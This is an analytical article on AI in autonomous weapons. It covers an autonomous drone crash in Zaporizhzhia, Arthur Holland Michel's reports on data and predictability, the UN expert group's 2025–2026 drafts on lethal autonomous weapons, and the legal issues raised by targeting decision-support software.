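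The Insider reports that the drone crashed after failing to manoeuvre around a building near the station. A discrepancy between development and deployment is the data problem that best fits the crash. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the developers had trained the drone in virtual reality, and a simulated street may differ from a real one in ways that affect the camera images. Incomplete data are also possible, if the stored terrain images didn't show the building properly, and so are low-quality data, if the camera didn't show the wall clearly. No account mentions deliberately false data. The cause may not have been data, since a gust of wind or a slow turn could also have led to the crash. Investigators would need the camera footage, the record of the drone's steering commands and details of the simulation to determine the cause.

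The Russian developers may know even less about the crash than the Ukrainians do, because the drone sent no radio signals and its remains are in Ukrainian hands. The developers would have had almost no evidence to use in repeated assessments.

The responsibility paradox hardly arises here. Anyone who sends waves of experimental drones at a petrol station in a city can expect people to die, whether the drones hit the tanks or a nearby wall. The paradox would be much harder to resolve if the target had been lawful, such as a fuel depot at a military base, and a drone had hit a house on the way.

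Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Deaths from other autonomous drones had already been reported. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a June *New Scientist* report on a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to the Ukrainian manufacturer, ten quadcopters had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

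### The case against "more data"

An engineer who learned of such a crash might want to collect more data. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, which Chatham House published in April 2023, questions whether more data always helps. The paper is mainly about civilian policy. Holland Michel reviewed national AI strategies, bills, technical literature and critical commentary, and held an online roundtable of experts in March 2022. He identified four assumptions that he thought governments repeated without enough evidence, and offered a counterpoint to each. His method shows how common the assumptions were, but he used his own judgement to choose the four and weigh the evidence against them.

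Arthur Holland Michel disputes the claim that a state needs as much data as possible to succeed in AI. Collecting data, he argues, is much cheaper and easier than using them well. Developers have to remove errors and match the data closely to the task. A system for diagnosing patients, for instance, can't learn from the records of another country's hospitals, and even records from a different region of the same country may make it less accurate. Data that fit the task at first also stop fitting it as the world changes, which engineers call distribution shift.

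Suppose a weapon's tank detector misses 2% of tanks in the desert and 30% in snow, and a quarter of the tanks it has to find are in snow. Overall it misses 9%. Its developers then collect ten times as many desert pictures and halve the desert rate to 1%, which lowers the overall rate only to 8.25%. Collecting enough winter pictures to halve the snow rate instead would have lowered it to 5.25%. In war the missing pictures may be the hardest to get, because they show places the army hasn't fought in or equipment the enemy hasn't revealed. Simulation can supply some of them, but it contains only what its makers thought to include. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), which cites *Known Unknowns*, is a primer on such synthetic data.

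Even data that match the setting perfectly may not give a good result. A chatbot trained on unmoderated internet forums would learn from an accurate record of what people write there, but few people would want to use it. Holland Michel writes that, for a sufficiently complex task, "all data are 'garbage'", because they are more limited and biased than the reality they represent. That is too sweeping, since a limited dataset can be good enough for a limited job. In his formal counterpoint, he makes the more careful and defensible claim that not every application will benefit from more data, and that the risks of collecting them will sometimes outweigh the gains.

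Collecting more data creates privacy and security risks. A new government can revoke the protections under which an earlier one gathered personal records. Datasets also spread beyond anyone's control. Microsoft withdrew a public collection of images of more than 100,000 "celebrities", many of them journalists, after it emerged that companies building surveillance technology had used it. Someone who breaks into a large store of data can also "poison" it, so that systems trained on it perform badly or dangerously. A bigger dataset may therefore expose a military to false data in a new way.

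### The other three assumptions, and what has changed

Holland Michel also disputes that AI is intelligent in the way people are. He argues that when governments assume it is, they weigh speculative benefits against proven harms as if both were equally certain. He would give failures more weight than successes when judging whether a technology is ready.

He calls the idea of an AI race between states misleading because having more AI doesn't guarantee an advantage, and the fear of falling behind gives governments a reason to skip safeguards. He is also sceptical of the indexes that rank countries in this race. One index gives equal weight to whether a country has an AI strategy and how many of its people use the internet.

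Holland Michel argues that fairness and accountability in AI depend on the institutions that use it, so an organisation that isn't accountable is unlikely to run an accountable system. He disagrees with the idea that engineers can build ethics into AI.

Several of his statements about what AI can't do are now out of date. In 2023 he described AI as imitating narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks, and language models as able to write a passable school essay. Such models now do professional software work and have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. He also wondered whether the AI boom was nearly over, but it continued. When he wrote, autonomous vehicles had "yet to be deployed at scale", but driverless taxis now operate commercially in several cities. In 2021 he, Spazian and Anand judged that systems carrying out every step of a mission on their own were in all likelihood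 neither technically feasible, militarily desirable nor legally permissible. People still chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but the claims about feasibility and desirability look doubtful now that cheap drones can find their own way and pick the final target.

His warnings about how AI fails have held up better. He argued that success in digital settings such as games doesn't prove that a system will work in the physical world, and better performance in those settings doesn't refute that. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons with AI to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty and "latent failure modes", which are faults that stay hidden until certain conditions trigger them.

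## Use in autonomous-weapons diplomacy and the extension to decision support

### How the two reports reached delegates

UNIDIR presented both reports alongside meetings of the GGE. *The Black Box, Unlocked* came out during the group's September 2020 session. On 10 August 2021, Holland Michel discussed *Known Unknowns* with Maria Vanina Martinez, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, at an online side event for delegates. Side events are optional, so delegates could hear the findings at these briefings but did not necessarily use them.

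In the institute's 2021 paper, Spazian and colleagues took the GGE's agenda topic by topic and listed what UNIDIR's 15 studies since 2013 had found on each. On human control, they cited *The Black Box, Unlocked* for the point that control succeeds only if the system is predictable and understandable enough. On definitions, they cited *Known Unknowns* for the argument that states should look at an autonomous weapon as a "system of systems", including its sensors and control interfaces, and not only at its AI. A definition limited to the AI would leave out sensor problems, such as a dusty lens, that can cause the AI to make mistakes.

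The reports' influence on what states wrote is harder to show. Delegates were already discussing predictability in 2019, before either report existed, and the ICRC was independently pressing the same point. The group's draft of December 2025 contains several ideas that resemble Holland Michel's but cites no research. The documented use is therefore UNIDIR's own briefing of delegates, and the similar ideas in the draft may have developed independently. UNIDIR still works directly with delegates. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four morning workshops that UNIDIR held during the GGE's last session in 2026, where delegates applied the law to imagined operations with autonomous weapons.

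### The proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it wanted limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons operate, and the situations in which armies use them.

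Holland Michel pointed out that the first ban concerns a weapon's effects. A drone that takes an unforeseeable route could still be legal if its users could foresee what it would destroy. He thought that the proposed limits could make effects more predictable but that a minimum level of predictability would be hard to measure.

A calculation with invented numbers supports him on the limits. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 2% of the buses it encounters. If it patrols a closed road for an hour and encounters five buses, its users should expect 0.1 wrongful attacks. If it patrols a town for a day and encounters 600, they should expect 12, even though its error rate is the same.

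A cap on the number of attacks is also useful against known unknowns, because a drone that can attack only three times can't wrongly hit more than three buses, even if the 2% figure is badly mistaken. However, the cap doesn't limit how many people each attack kills, and one full bus could hold fifty people.

One objection, raised at an ICRC conference in 2024, was that a focus on predictability will not prevent the worst outcomes. The objection clearly has some merit. A weapon that kills everyone who enters a valley is perfectly predictable, and so is one that fires at every person carrying a rifle, including soldiers trying to surrender.

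But predictability still matters in those cases, because a commander who knows what the weapon will do to surrendering soldiers can't later call their deaths an accident. Existing law forbids such attacks. A predictability rule is meant for a different case, where a commander orders what looks like a lawful attack and the weapon carries out an unlawful one. The objection shows that predictability isn't enough on its own, but the ICRC never proposed it as the only rule. The objection is stronger against a text that keeps the predictability rule and drops the others, which is roughly what the GGE was considering by the summer of 2026.

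Holland Michel also argued in 2021 that a reported drone attack in Libya should spur states to act on autonomous weapons without waiting for clearer proof that they were in use. That March, a UN panel had reported that forces loyal to Libya's government used drones to pursue retreating fighters during fighting a year earlier. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and described the weapons as able to attack without a data link to an operator.

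The panel didn't show that a drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone while acting alone, so the case is weak evidence that autonomous weapons had already killed people. It is better evidence that outsiders may be unable to tell afterwards whether a human picked the target. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could at least cite drones that had no antennas.

### Predictability in the group's drafts

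In 2023 the member states told the GGE to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a single working draft.

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It says states should limit those effects by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning as it operates. The draft also calls for testing with realistic simulations and for "understandable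 human-machine interfaces".

Much of this corresponds to Holland Michel's categories, especially predictability of effects, but the draft used neither "predictable" nor "explainable". Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants at a January 2026 consultation objected that the group's previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

By July the language was back in a draft that, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), kept the ban on effects nobody can anticipate and added requirements that the weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander could satisfy the ban by using an opaque weapon only over empty sea, where there is nothing for it to hit by mistake. The added requirements apply to the weapon itself, so its developers would have to meet them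 wherever it was used.

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but thought it had two serious gaps. The draft didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its normal route. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack the bus as a troop carrier might behave exactly as its users predicted but reach the bus after the soldiers had left, when the people on board were civilians. A tank is much less likely than a bus to change status between launch and impact.

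Delegates also disagreed about terminology. Australia told the group that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" were difficult to use because they have separate technical meanings, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, In den Bosch says he removed the word "adequate" because it was ambiguous. He says he also made clear that a weapon's effects must be predictable as well as its operation.

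The second change brought the text closer to what a commander needs to know. The first removed the vague qualifier from "predictable", which left governments with no wording to interpret when deciding how predictable a weapon must be. They still have to decide this, because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

On 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, In den Bosch circulated another revision. He acknowledged that some delegations did not think the disputed terms were agreed concepts in international humanitarian law or had a shared interpretation. According to the transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he kept the paragraph because many delegations valued it, and added wording to clarify what each term required in this context. The group was in effect writing a small version of the common taxonomy that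 Holland Michel had recommended six years earlier.

In den Bosch made another, seemingly minor change that day. He thought it was difficult to ensure that people understand something, so the text would instead ensure that it "can be understood". In Holland Michel's account, understandability depends on the person as much as the system, and the new wording makes the person easier to overlook. A state could argue that a weapon meets the standard because its engineers can understand it in a laboratory, even if the soldier who launches it can't. The older wording would have given the state more reason to check whether the soldier understood it.

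### The adopted report and the review conference

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the convention's review conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he highlighted a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability or explainability by name.

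Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Russia welcomed the report but still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control the weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

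The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly appealed for such negotiations on 25 August. They warned that future generations would ask whether leaders had acted "when there was still a chance to set limits", and called the November review conference the clearest path to a binding instrument.

On 20 November the conference decided that the GGE should keep drafting rules until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. States did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and they left the group to recommend whether the rules should be binding. Any one state can block that recommendation.

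Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the questions the group had left open. Events since 2024 partly support the other side, since a mandate that avoided the question of legal force led to a text that Russia, China and the United Kingdom all accepted. But states give up less by accepting a text when they expect no binding result.

### Where a weapon system ends

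The adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), compares this wording with earlier drafts, which described the components as "functionally integrated". That phrase would have excluded a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Sari doubts In den Bosch's view that the new wording has the same meaning.

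He is concerned about networks in which one sensor may spot a possible target, a second confirm it and a third guide the weapon. These roles may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could cover any component that could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to include all of them in a legal review. *Known Unknowns* gives a reason to welcome this, since bad data can enter through any of those components. But reviewers can hardly test a combination that forms only on the day of the attack. If any of 20 sensors could fill each of the three roles, and no sensor filled two at once, there would be 6,840 possible arrangements.

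The characterisation also leaves out many uses of the same software. A program that finds vehicles in drone footage might pass their coordinates directly to a weapon or display them to an officer who decides whether to attack. In the second case the program is a decision-support system, and the group's rules don't apply if a human must always make that decision.

### When software advises and a human decides

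Holland Michel turned to decision support systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 ICRC paper. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, which studies humanitarian law and human rights, launched it at the same event as a separate report on expert workshops about AI in decisions to use force. That report reflects discussions among many participants, while the paper is Holland Michel's own study of what the software does and where its limitations matter legally.

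Holland Michel writes that decision-support software may display, synthesise or analyse information, or propose ways to reach a goal, and that it often significantly influences the people making decisions. He expects that influence to grow as machine learning, data collection and communications improve.

The influence can accumulate in stages, as in a planned strike on a warehouse. At first the software only displays drone footage on a map, and the commander can see that no camera has covered the rear of the building. Then it synthesises the footage with phone signals and informants' reports into one entry labelled "arms store", and the commander may no longer be able to see the gap in coverage. Next it analyses the surroundings and estimates that four civilians are nearby. Finally it proposes three ways to carry out the strike and ranks them by expected harm.

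The commander may choose the best of the software's three options and still fail to take a feasible precaution. If the market next door closes at six, waiting might be safest, but the software may not have offered that option. People are much less likely to notice a missing recommendation than to question one they are shown.

Speed adds to the difficulty. In an invented example, an officer has an eight-hour shift to review proposed targets. That allows 96 minutes for each of five targets, but less than five minutes for each of a hundred. Suppose ten of the hundred are wrong. Reviewers might catch eight of the errors if they had the original footage and plenty of time, but only one if they had a one-line summary and a few minutes. A human approves every strike in both cases, so both would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

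Holland Michel's earlier categories need some adjustment for decision-support software. Operational predictability matters less because the software takes no action of its own. Technical predictability matters as much as before, since advice that was accurate in one city may be poor in the next. The effects also depend on the officers who use the software. If one headquarters checks every recommendation and another accepts them all, the same software will lead to different numbers of deaths. To foresee this, a military would have to test the software together with the people who will use it, under the time pressure they will face.

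Human decisions also affect who can fairly be held responsible. A commander who doubts the software can look for other evidence before anyone fires, which the user of a weapon already in flight can't do, so it is fairer to hold the commander responsible. But the commander's approval can also hide the software's role. If the file records only that a major approved the target, investigators may blame the major's judgement and never examine the program that produced a hundred such files that day.

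The ICRC took a similar view of decision support in 2025. It held that AI should support human judgement in decisions to use force and must not replace it, and that the people involved keep their legal duties. It had proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but it did not propose a general ban on decision-support software. The difference is reasonable if a human can catch an error before the attack. Reviewers who catch one error in ten add little protection, and software that advises them is almost the same in practice as a weapon that decides. Rules for decision support would therefore have to cover how much time reviewers get and whether they can see the original evidence.
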